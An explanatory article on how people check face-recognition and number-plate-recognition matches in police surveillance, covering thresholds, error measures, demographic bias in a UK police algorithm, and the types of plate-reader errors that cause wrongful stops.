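# Human verification of face and number-plate recognition matches in public surveillance

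## What is checked when a person verifies a face or number-plate match?

Police forces and other public bodies use software to look for people by their faces and vehicles by their number plates. The software compares a camera image with stored photographs, or the text of a plate with a list of wanted vehicles, and reports any match. Human verification means that a person checks the match before anyone acts on it. In 2024 live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales, and police ran 252,798 searches with stored images, according to a briefing by Joe Murphy for POST, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. The Home Office promises in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that "a trained police officer will always check what the system has found".

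An invented case shows how much can depend on the human check. A camera in a phone shop in Derby films a man slipping two handsets into his coat. The investigating officer sends a still to a colleague trained in face searches, and the face recognition software returns a page of similar custody photographs. The fourth shows a man from Plymouth whom police arrested six years ago and released without charge. The colleague decides the two pictures show the same man and passes on his name. Nobody asks where the Plymouth man was that afternoon. Two days later officers arrest him at home and hold him in a cell for the evening, where he tells them he has never been to Derby.

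The colleague, the only one whose part involved comparing two pictures, could have looked longer at the ears and jaw and rejected the match. Whoever manages the custody photographs could have deleted one that the force no longer had reason to keep. The investigating officer could have phoned the man's employer. The arresting officers could have asked whether a resemblance gave them grounds for an arrest.

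### From a camera image to a face match

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, converts the face's features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares this template with those of stored faces. It gives each pair a similarity score. The picture of the unknown person is called the probe image, and the stored picture is called the reference image.

Once the software has converted the photographs into templates, which are sets of numbers, it compares only the templates. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, states that templates are proprietary to each algorithm, so a force that changes its software must generate new ones from the original images. The reviewer (the person who accepts or rejects the match) looks at the two faces rather than the templates, and cannot tell from the photographs why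 the software gave a high score.

Similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold for how alike two faces must be to count as a match. POST reports that some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard anything lower. A score can be interpreted only in relation to the algorithm that produced it, and 0.6 does not mean a 60 per cent chance that the faces belong to the same person.

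A live system sends an alert when a passer-by's score exceeds the threshold. A search with a stored image usually produces a candidate list of the most similar reference images, ranked by score. If the operator has set the software to return a fixed number of faces, it will fill the list even when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

Unlocking a phone with its owner's face uses the same kind of software as public surveillance, but the problem is easier. The person holding the phone implicitly claims to be its owner, and the software tests that claim in a one-to-one comparison with the owner's picture. Engineers often call this "verification", which can be confused with verification by a person. Fussey (2025), in *Facial recognition*, treats the distinction between one-to-one and one-to-many comparison as the main one in the field. Police nearly always make one-to-many comparisons.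 They search a watchlist or gallery, a set of reference images that may number in the thousands or millions, and the person in the probe image has not claimed to be any of the people in it. This is harder because each additional reference image adds another chance of a lookalike.

UK police run such searches in three ways, and the person who checks the result is differently placed in each.

| | Live | Retrospective | Operator-initiated |
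|---|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Still from video of people walking past a camera | Still from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell or social media, after an event | Photograph that an officer takes of someone on the spot |
| Searched against | Watchlist compiled for that operation | Usually custody photographs on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records | List of known people, through a phone app |
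| Who compares the images | Officer near the camera, with help from the system's operator | Trained operator, then the investigating officer | Officer who took the photograph |

In live use, the reviewer has only seconds to check a match because the passer-by is walking away. The College of Policing calls this check "adjudication" and tells officers to consider anything that might have caused an error, such as dim light, a head covering or the algorithm itself. If an officer then approaches the person, conversation and documents can correct a mistaken match. The College calls an alert a "true alert" if the reviewer thinks the images match, and a "confirmed true alert" only after officers have engaged with the person. Operator-initiated searches also take place face to face.

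In a retrospective search, the reviewer has more time but does not meet the person. They compare a still image with a custody photograph, which may be old. In one case in the Home Office guide, the matching photograph had been taken 14 years earlier. The resulting name goes to an investigator, and the arresting officer may be the first to see the suspect in person.

### From a number plate to a hit

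Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) works on text, which makes the comparison simpler. A camera photographs the vehicle, and software finds the plate and converts its characters into letters and digits. The system records this plate read with the time and place. It then searches for the same text on a hotlist, the list of plates that police want, and reports a hit if it finds a match. The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) allow a fixed camera four seconds from read to alarm.

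In this last step, the plate's text must match a list entry exactly, so no similarity threshold is needed. The uncertainty comes from the earlier step of reading the plate, when dirt or a badly placed screw can make one character look like another. The standards require cameras to read 95 per cent of captured plates accurately, so a camera can meet them and still misread some plates.

A reviewer can catch a misread by comparing the text with the "plate patch", a close-up image of the plate. Cameras under police control must supply a plate patch. An overview image, which could show the vehicle's make, model and colour, is optional. Some cameras that belong to other organisations send the police no images, so a reviewer can check only the text until an officer sees the vehicle.

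### Four questions inside one check

When an official says that somebody has verified a match, the word may cover any of these:

- Do the images show the same face, or does the plate really carry the text that the software read?
- Is the entry on the list correct, and is it still current?
- Does anything connect this person or vehicle with the offence?
- Does the law permit what the officers intend to do?

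Looking at the images can answer the question about sameness. It cannot answer the other three, however skilled the reviewer.

A reviewer with a clear close-up can establish the characters on a plate, but whether two photographs show the same person remains a judgement. The College therefore reserves the word "confirmed" for what officers learn after approaching the person. A correctly read plate can also mislead if someone has put a copy of it on another car. An overview image helps reviewers detect this if the list entry describes the vehicle that should carry the plate.

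Checking a plate against the camera image does not show whether it still belongs on the hotlist. Suppose that police return a stolen car to its owner, but nobody removes the plate from the list. The next camera reads the plate correctly, the reviewer confirms every character, and officers stop the owner. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* require agencies to keep their lists accurate and review them at least once every 28 days. A list that nobody reviews can stay on the national system for up to 56 days before deletion. Entries can become outdated within these limits, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the car is still missing has to ask whoever made the entry.

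Face databases have a similar fault. In its 2026 inspection, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found custody photographs still in use that police should have deleted under existing retention rules (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). A search can match such a photograph to the right person, but the photograph should not have been available to search.

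Linking a person or vehicle to an offence requires corroboration, which is evidence that ties them to it and does not derive from the match, such as a witness, phone records, stolen goods or a timed till receipt. A second officer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees provides a useful second opinion on whether they show the same person, but not corroboration. The need for corroboration is plain with vehicles, because the owner may have lent the car. The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) reminds investigators that the data record a vehicle's movements and not an individual's. The need is easier to miss with faces, because the match already points to a person, but the man on the shop's camera may be the thief's unwitting friend or the next customer in the queue.

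A person's link to an offence usually needs more checking after a retrospective match than after a live one. In a live operation, somebody has usually made that link already, which is why the person's photograph is on the watchlist, and the match only locates them. In a retrospective search, the match may be the only reason to suspect the person. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), published alongside its guide of the same title, describes a retrospective match as "only ever one piece of intelligence".

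LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and required further inquiries before enforcement action. The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. These officers were treating a judgement that two images show the same person as a judgement that the person is guilty, or at least could not clearly distinguish the two.

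What the law allows police to do after a match depends on the watchlist entry as well as the person. Watchlists can include missing and vulnerable people alongside suspects. A correct match to a missing 14-year-old gives police a reason to find out whether she is safe, but not to arrest her. Some vehicle lists are only for monitoring, so a hit on one does not call for a stop. According to the *Police use of facial recognition* factsheet, an officer making an arrest must have reasonable grounds for thinking the person is responsible for an offence, and a justification for arresting them. Fussey describes a looser practice for lesser powers, writing that in the UK a computer's face match counts as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search in the street. The two accounts concern different powers and may both be right. If so, police can lawfully search a person on a suspicion that began with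 software, with the officer's judgement about the pictures as the only human contribution.

Fussey thinks that people easily overstate what human adjudication can do, and that it can become an empty façade of regulation. This judgment is harsh, because human checks do remove errors. It is more accurate when people take "an officer checked" to mean that the officer answered all four questions, when the officer answered only one.

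### False positives, false negatives and who pays for them

A false positive is a reported match between different people or vehicles. A false negative is a failure to report a match that exists, as when a wanted man walks past the camera and no alert follows. Police choose the threshold for reporting a match. The Home Office explains in *Police use of facial recognition* that lowering the threshold flags more people who are on the list and more who are not, while raising it flags fewer of both.

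A false positive harms someone uninvolved in the matter, while a false negative can harm a victim whose attacker stays free, anyone the attacker hurts next, or a missing child whom nobody finds. A false negative can also harm an innocent driver who hopes that a camera will support an alibi, if the camera missed the car. The College of Policing warns that a vehicle's absence from the plate records does not prove that it was elsewhere.

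A reviewer can reject a false positive but cannot correct a false negative, because the reviewer never sees the people the software missed. The reviewer can also add a false negative by wrongly rejecting a true match. Misses are hard to count because they leave no record. To measure them, police forces can put their own staff on a test list, the "Blue Watchlist", and have those staff walk past the camera in the crowd.

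Published figures for false positives need careful reading because they can be calculated in two ways. The false alert rate, as the College of Policing defines it, is the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone who walks past. The false alert share is the proportion of alerts that are wrong, which is what matters to an officer checking one. In the College's simplified example, the system finds 9 out of 10 people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 1 passer-by in 1,000. If 10,000 people walk past, 10 of them on the watchlist, the system will produce about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. More than half of the alerts are then wrong, even though the false alert rate is only 0.1 per cent.

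If the reviewer rejects a false alert at the screen, the passer-by never learns of it. If the reviewer accepts it, the mildest outcome is a penalty notice, as when a council camera misreads a plate in a bus lane and the wrong keeper has to contest the notice. Police can respond faster. Under the *National ANPR Service* data protection assessment, officers may go out to stop a listed vehicle when it passes a camera, and the driver of a wrongly matched car is delayed for some minutes at the roadside. If the list entry warns of a violent offender or a firearm, armed officers may attend and order the occupants out of the car at gunpoint.

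A false face match can lead to arrest at home, far from the scene of the offence. The past wrongful arrests listed by the campaign group Big Brother Watch include those of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer in Harlesden, London, whose case reached court. If a court refuses bail, a defendant may wait months in jail for somebody to disprove the match. By then a prosecutor and a judge have also handled the case, each with some reason to assume that someone had already checked the match.

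## How often are face matches wrong, and why does that call for a person?

Published error rates for face recognition divide the number of errors by different totals. Police forces usually publish the false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts per passer-by, rather than the false alert share, which is the share of alerts that are wrong. A third measure, the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software reports as a match. In a single afternoon, the same system can have a false match rate of one in many millions and a false alert share above one half.

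### From one comparison to a crowd

Face recognition software with a hypothetical false match rate of one in a million would almost never unlock a phone for a stranger, because it compares each face only with the owner's. If the same software checked faces from a street camera against a watchlist of 10,000 people, it would make 10,000 comparisons for everyone who walked past. The chance of at least one false match for each person would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or just under 1 per cent. If 100,000 people passed and none were on the list, about 1,000 would trigger an alert.

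Searches of stored photographs involve far more comparisons. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database reports about 19 million custody images, which police search around 25,000 times a month. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, each search would return about 19 false matches on average, even if the person in the probe image had never been in custody.

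Real software can do much better than one false match in a million comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested Corsight's Apollo 4, a live system, and Essex Police published the results. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a false positive rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines this rate by people in the video who are not on the watchlist, although the Biometric Update article describes the first figure as 1 in 5,700 "matches". A list one tenth as long therefore produced one tenth as many errors per passer-by, as expected. Both results equal roughly one false match in 100 million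 comparisons. At that rate, the imaginary crowd of 100,000 would set off about 10 false alerts instead of 1,000. The software also missed 11 per cent of the people on the watchlist.

Multiplying a rate by the length of a list gives a fair average, but errors cluster on particular faces. Some people have many lookalikes in a database and others have none. In a separate NPL test, a pair of identical twins scored within the range typical of two photographs of one person.

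### Errors per face and errors per alert

Western Australia's police ended a five-month trial of live face recognition on 31 October 2026. The force's page *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final count as 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts, and reports the error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is a share of all faces scanned. The same nine errors are 3.1 per cent of alerts, or about one in 32. The lower rate is relevant to a shopper deciding whether to worry about the camera, but an officer approaching someone because of an alert should consider the higher one.

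Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* wrongly calls 0.00065 per cent the "false match rate". That figure is a share of the faces scanned, but a false match rate is calculated per comparison, and the software compared every face with every photograph on the list.

Critics of the trial also had problems with numbers. On its second day, Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, condemned it with an example in which a 0.1 per cent error rate among 100,000 people produces 100 false alarms for a single suspect. The reasoning is sound, but the rate that police later reported was about 150 times lower. UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial* reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected to how police calculated the rate and argued that they should also count how many of the 122 arrests end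 in convictions. That number would be worth knowing, but it doesn't measure whether the matches were correct, because a court may acquit a man who was correctly identified as wanted on a warrant.

It is less clear what police counted as an incorrect alert. Officers in the trial looked at each alert before deciding whether to approach anyone, and the force could have counted errors before or after that check. It does not specify which on its page. Commissioner Col Blanch told reporters that nobody was arrested on a false alert but that each one "did result in an interaction", according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). If the software made only nine mistakes, officers caught none of them at the screen. If officers rejected other incorrect alerts at the screen and the force left those out, the software made more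 than nine mistakes. The published total therefore cannot be used to show both that the software is accurate and that the officers' check works.

Police treat 283 alerts as correct, but arrests, encounters with registered sex offenders and welfare checks add up to only 278, and to fewer people than that if anyone falls into two categories. Where officers never reached the person, nobody confirmed the match.

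London's figures are better documented. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met evidently counted false alerts whether or not officers stopped the person, so checking the match on screen prevented at most four of ten stops, and possibly fewer, since some of the four may have walked off. Ten cases are too few to calculate a rate, but they are a reason not to assume that officers will recognise a false alert when they see one. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* noted that the Met had not published a newer annual report by November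 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025, again with none leading to an arrest.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the annual report were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If a quarter were, it would do so less than one time in 2,000.

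The British Transport Police, who police the railways, tried live facial recognition cameras at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The table compares this pilot with the other two operations. The Met's share of wrong alerts and its count of faces come from South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and its number of alerts is calculated from that share.

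| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | over 3.5 million | about 2,100 | 12 | about 0.0003% | 0.56% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 0.0003% | 100% |

The last two operations did equally well per face scanned. They differed in how many people on the watchlist happened to walk past. A single alert proves little about the stations, but a later count was similar. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 500,000 faces scanned, still one false match, and no arrests that came directly from the cameras.

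Police can lower the share of wrong alerts without better software by choosing where they scan and who is on the list. In Western Australia, exactly half of the 292 alerts were for registered sex offenders, whom officers "engaged with" and mostly did not arrest. Without that category on the list, the share of wrong alerts could have been as high as 6 per cent. A force can also raise the share by moving its van from a street where many wanted people live to a railway concourse. South West Londoner reports that 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts in 2020 were wrong. Some of the fall since then must be due to the software and the threshold, but any change in lists and locations would also have affected the share.

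### How the police database algorithm did in the laboratory

Live operations produce some evidence about errors because officers meet the people matched. Retrospective searches usually produce none until somebody investigates, so the best evidence about their errors comes from laboratory tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, describes a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the algorithm that UK police use to search the Police National Database.

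The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It added their reference photographs to about 180,000 custody images from the Met, in equal numbers for Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the person in the probe image was in the database, and the laboratory measured how often the software returned the right photograph. In another 3,914, the person was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

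Without a threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This result is of limited use because, without a threshold, the software also returns a full list of strangers when the right person is absent. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds on Cognitec's scale.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all groups | Asian | Black | White |
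|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

The widely reported false positive rates of 5.5 per cent for Black faces, 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces apply at a threshold of 0.80. They are shares of searches, not of comparisons or matches. The gap between white faces and the other two groups is statistically significant, but the gap between Asian and Black faces is not. Black women had the worst results at this threshold, with false positives in 9.9 per cent of searches, against 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. People under 42 also had worse results than older people.

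The ratio of false positives between groups is a poor measure of the problem on its own. At a match threshold of 0.80, false positives are about a hundred times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 they are only about five times as common, because false positives have become common for everyone. At that threshold, seven in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database return somebody else.

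The Home Office says in its summary that at the setting police use, the algorithm returns a true match in over 99 per cent of searches, and that it is more likely to return wrong people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It does not say what the setting is. In the laboratory's results, the true-match rate reaches 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, and is 97.4 per cent at 0.85. The Home Office's figure therefore suggests that police were using a threshold of 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are plain.

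Two features of the test make these percentages hard to apply to real searches, and they have opposite effects. The real database holds about a hundred times as many images, and the average number of false candidates per search grows in proportion. At a threshold of 0.80 and with good photographs, a search might therefore return around three wrong candidates, instead of one in every 37 searches. The real collection also has a different mix of people, which would change this estimate.

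The other feature is picture quality. The test images were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police search with stills from shop cameras and doorbells. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores of both true and false pairs, so a force may need a different threshold. A blurred picture of the right man can score below a threshold that a sharp one would clear. The Western Australia Police Force cites evaluations of its live software by the NPL and by NIST, the US standards institute, as showing high accuracy "in controlled environments", but conditions on a street, such as rain, are not controlled.

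A false positive in a retrospective search harms the person in the custody photograph, not the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory found that most wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, and that the choice of probe images can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. It recalculated its results as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. White men make up 69 per cent of those arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, would be 29 per cent of the people wrongly placed first. Asian men make up 7 per cent of arrests but would be 27 per cent of the people wrongly placed first, and Black women make up 1 per cent of arrests but would be 9 per cent. The calculation still assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, so it illustrates how the bias works and does not estimate what has happened.

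### The month when police raised the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, fifteen months before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the decision was reversed the following month.

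At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, which the forces called investigative leads. The documents do not count correct matches, so it is unclear how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The laboratory's results suggest that few did. On good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 loses only about two true matches in a hundred, while false positives fall from 13.1 per cent of searches to 0.2 per cent. But if police images are much worse than the test images, many correct matches have low scores and the higher threshold would have excluded real suspects. In that case, the forces' complaint could be fair. Somebody would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out how many were correct.

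If half the people in a force's probe images are in the database, the same results imply that lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 finds two or three more of the right people per 1,000 searches, but adds 52 searches that return a stranger. This is a poor tradeoff if police act on whatever the software returns. It can be reasonable if a trained person checks every candidate and rejects the strangers, since the extra false matches then mainly take up the reviewer's time.

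A Home Office spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process". According to the department's summary, a trained user and an investigating officer must each assess every possible match. The department says this safeguard existed before the laboratory's report and reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police also reissued their training and guidance. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government repeats the argument and says it has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

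Human review may well be a good safeguard, but the laboratory's work provides no evidence for it, because the laboratory left human review out of the test. Even if review reduced false matches, it would not narrow the relative gap between groups if reviewers were equally accurate for everyone. Suppose that reviewers wrongly accept one false candidate in ten, whatever the person's race or sex. At a threshold of 0.80, they would cut the rate of false matches for Black women from 9.9 per cent of searches to about 1 per cent, and the rate for white women from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. Black women would still be falsely matched about a hundred times as often. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches for the groups on which the software is worse, and that would need to be tested rather than assumed.

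Others with a formal role in oversight were unhappy. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote on behalf of police and crime commissioners of a "concerning in-built bias". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the problem only a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Wilding and Boffey write that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and varying performance across racial groups.

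As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the NPCC documents. This is somewhat reassuring, but forces can only report the wrongful arrests they recognise, and it is not known how many people officers questioned because of a wrong match.

### How sure is sure enough?

No threshold removes false positives without losing some true matches, at least with the old algorithm. So a force needs some way of deciding how likely a match must be before officers do something about it. The standard answer compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the match is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong match, and *M* the cost of failing to act on a right one. Acting risks (1 − *p*) × *W*, and doing nothing risks *p* × *M*. It is better to act when

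*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

If a wrong arrest is 100 times worse than a missed one, the odds that the match is right have to be better than 100 to 1 to justify an arrest, which means a probability above 99 per cent.

Under this rule, the same alert can justify one action but not another. In Western Australia, alerts were right about 31 times for each time they were wrong. That is more than enough to justify approaching someone and asking their name, since a mistake means a few awkward minutes for that person, but it is not enough for an arrest, which requires 100 to 1. The force's own policy likewise does not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest. If the alert is for a missing child, officers should go and look even when the match is probably wrong, because failing to find her could be a disaster, while mistakenly approaching another girl would do little harm.

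In a retrospective search, the odds that a match is right also depend on how likely the person in the probe image was to be in the database, which is unknown to the reviewer and unavailable to the software. With the laboratory's figures for a threshold of 0.80, right results outnumber wrong ones by about 37 to 1 if half of the people police search for are in the database, but by only about 4 to 1 if one in ten is. At a threshold of 0.70, with one in ten in the database, a returned match is three times as likely to be wrong as right. The reviewer could see the same score in all three cases.

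A human check multiplies the odds that a match is correct by the reviewer's true acceptance rate (how often they accept a pair of images that shows one person) divided by their false acceptance rate (how often they accept a pair that shows two). A hypothetical reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of true pairs and 10 per cent of false ones improves the odds ninefold. Even odds would become 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance that the match is correct. Most people would consider that a good reviewer, but the result would still fall far short of the odds needed for an arrest if the threshold were 100 to 1.

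Even this estimate is generous, because the software selects matches for their similarity, and faces that fool software may also fool people. Six of the Met's ten false alerts ended with an officer talking to the wrong person. A second reviewer who looks at the same two pictures will tend to make the same mistake as the first, and so adds less than another ninefold improvement. Corroboration that doesn't depend on the person's face, such as a phone record or a colleague who was with them at the time, does not have this weakness.

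The rule does not specify how to weigh a wrong arrest against a missed match. The two harm different people, so a ratio of 100 to 1 is a moral judgement. The forces that asked for the old threshold back made such a judgement too, without putting a number on it. Investigators also have options between acting on a doubtful match and doing nothing. They can often make a phone call first, which does not harm the suspect and may change the odds more than any further study of the photographs.

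### If the software stopped making mistakes

So far the argument for a person has rested on errors, which become less common as software improves. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's marketing manager says later versions are more accurate and much less biased than the one police use. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025) reports that in the NPL's test the replacement returned every right person and no wrong ones, for all groups, over a range of thresholds. The government plans to make the Idemia software available to forces in 2027.

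Software that produces no false positives in a laboratory test may still produce them in use. The Home Office describes the method and images as similar to those in the Cognitec test. If the number of searches was similar too, software with an actual false positive rate of 1 in 4,000 would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing the test without an error. Police run 25,000 searches a month on a much larger database with worse pictures. Still, the new software is clearly better, and if it performs as well on real images, reviewers will have much less to filter out, though there would still be other reasons for a human check.

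One reason to have a person check a match is that the software only compares two templates, whereas an officer may know that the wanted man is in prison, that he has a twin, or that the photograph on the list dates from his schooldays. Under the Western Australian guidance, officers should weigh the similarity of the images, the score, and environmental and technical factors, then decide from "their observations and any other relevant information" whether to approach the person. More accurate software would not correct an outdated list entry or a wrong inference from a correct match.

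Responsibility is another reason to involve a person. An arrest takes away somebody's liberty, and a person should have to answer for it. A named officer can give evidence about the decision, face discipline for it and learn from it. Software can do none of these things, and its supplier was not there when the decision was made. The Home Office insists that the algorithm makes no decisions about matches, which puts the responsibility on the reviewer and the investigator. That is fair to them only if they have the time, information and authority to reject a match, because an officer who must decide in ten seconds while a sergeant waits is mostly there to take the blame.

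Anyone the police stop also needs to hear reasons and to deal with someone who can be persuaded. A match score of 0.67 gives a passer-by nothing to dispute. If a reviewer says that both men have the same scar above the left eye, the man can refute that by pointing at his face. The reviewer's explanation may not be an honest account of how they decided, but it can be tested against the pictures. The Met's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. He could prove his identity to the officers who stopped him, but the burden was on him, and he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he did so.

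Having people present is not enough if they do not listen. The Corruption and Crime Commission (2025), which investigates police misconduct in Western Australia, reviewed the case of a man whom officers arrested, charged and refused bail under the wrong name, and who spent the night in custody. Whatever the source of the wrong name, the only ones who could have corrected it were people, and the Commission found that his attempts to tell them "went unanswered".

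## How do number-plate matches go wrong, and what must be checked before a stop?

An officer who can see a number plate can usually tell in seconds whether the camera read it correctly, which nobody can do with a face. Even so, US police have stopped drivers at gunpoint over hits that nobody had compared with the car. *When license plate readers get it wrong*, a six-month CBS News investigation, verified more than a dozen wrongful stops. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a US civil liberties law firm, puts the number in the dozens. Such cases tend to come to light through lawsuits and video, so they are better evidence of how hits go wrong than of how often they do.

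### Which check catches which error

The simplest error is a misread character. In Atherton, California, a plate reader misread an H as an M, and officers ordered a man on his way to work to lie on his stomach at gunpoint, as Gowri Nayar recounts for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. Comparing each character on the car's actual plate with the hotlist entry will catch this error.

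A match can also have the right characters but the wrong state. US states issue their own plates, so a car in one state can have the same number as a motorcycle in another, and the same can happen between countries. To catch the error, officers have to read the state name as well as the number, or notice that they are following the wrong kind of vehicle.

A hotlist entry may also be out of date, for example when a recovered car is still listed as stolen. The plate, make and colour then all match, so officers have to ask the agency that made the entry whether it is still current.

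Other hotlist entries are wrong from the start. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer whom police tracked and arrested in a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. The plate missing from a Los Angeles dealer was 34 03 DTM. Whoever recorded the theft left out the two small digits in the middle, so the hotlist entry was only 34 DTM. The plate reader also left out the small digits, so it reported a hit whenever it scanned the Range Rover. Checking the police report would not have revealed the mistake, because the report contained it too. Someone had to ask the dealer for the full number, or at least notice that the car's plate had two more characters than the entry.

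Thieves steal plates and copy them. If a robber drives with a copy of somebody else's plate, police may list that number and then stop its rightful owner. Comparing the owner's car with witnesses' descriptions of the robber's car will help, unless the robber picked the same model and colour.

Even when the plate, the entry and the vehicle are all correct, the person police want may not be in the car. For example, police may have listed the car because its registered owner has an outstanding warrant, but his daughter is driving it. Officers behind the car can sometimes see that the driver is the wrong age or sex, but otherwise they have to ask who the driver is.

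| Error | Check most likely to catch it | Why other checks can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Read every character on the car | The misread text really is on the hotlist, so a query on it comes back positive |
| Wrong state or country | Read the issuing state; compare the type of vehicle | The characters match |
| Outdated entry | Ask the agency that made the entry | Plate, make and colour all match |
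| Partial entry | Get the full number from whoever reported it | Every listed character is on the car |
| Stolen or copied plate | Compare make, model and colour with the registration and the description of the wanted car | The plate matches exactly |
| Different driver | Look at the driver, then ask for a name | It is the right vehicle |

Police can also use plate readers to look for suspects when they have no plate number. After a shooting in Detroit, officers knew that the attacker's car was a Dodge Charger, and they used plate readers to list the Chargers in the area. A camera two miles away had recorded one that belonged to Isoke Robinson. Nayar writes that police handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in the back of a patrol car and impounded her Charger for three weeks. The attacker's car was missing a fog light, but nobody checked whether hers was too. The readers had read her plate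 correctly, but only the model of her car connected her with the shooting.

### From misreads to false hits

Published accuracy figures usually describe how well cameras read plates, and they depend on which plates the testers counted. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* require a fixed camera to capture 98 per cent of the plates that a person could read from the camera's position, and to read 95 per cent of the captured plates correctly. It may therefore miss or misread about 7 per cent of legible plates. A camera in a moving police car has to capture only 80 per cent, so at the same read rate it may miss or misread 24 per cent.

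To test the read rate, a force checks at least 250 consecutive captured plates, in daylight and at night, and should repeat this every year with at least 250 reads. The sample is so small that a camera with a true read rate of only 93 per cent would pass about one test in ten. Cameras that supply no images need a further test every six months, because nobody can look back at the plate to see what the software got wrong.

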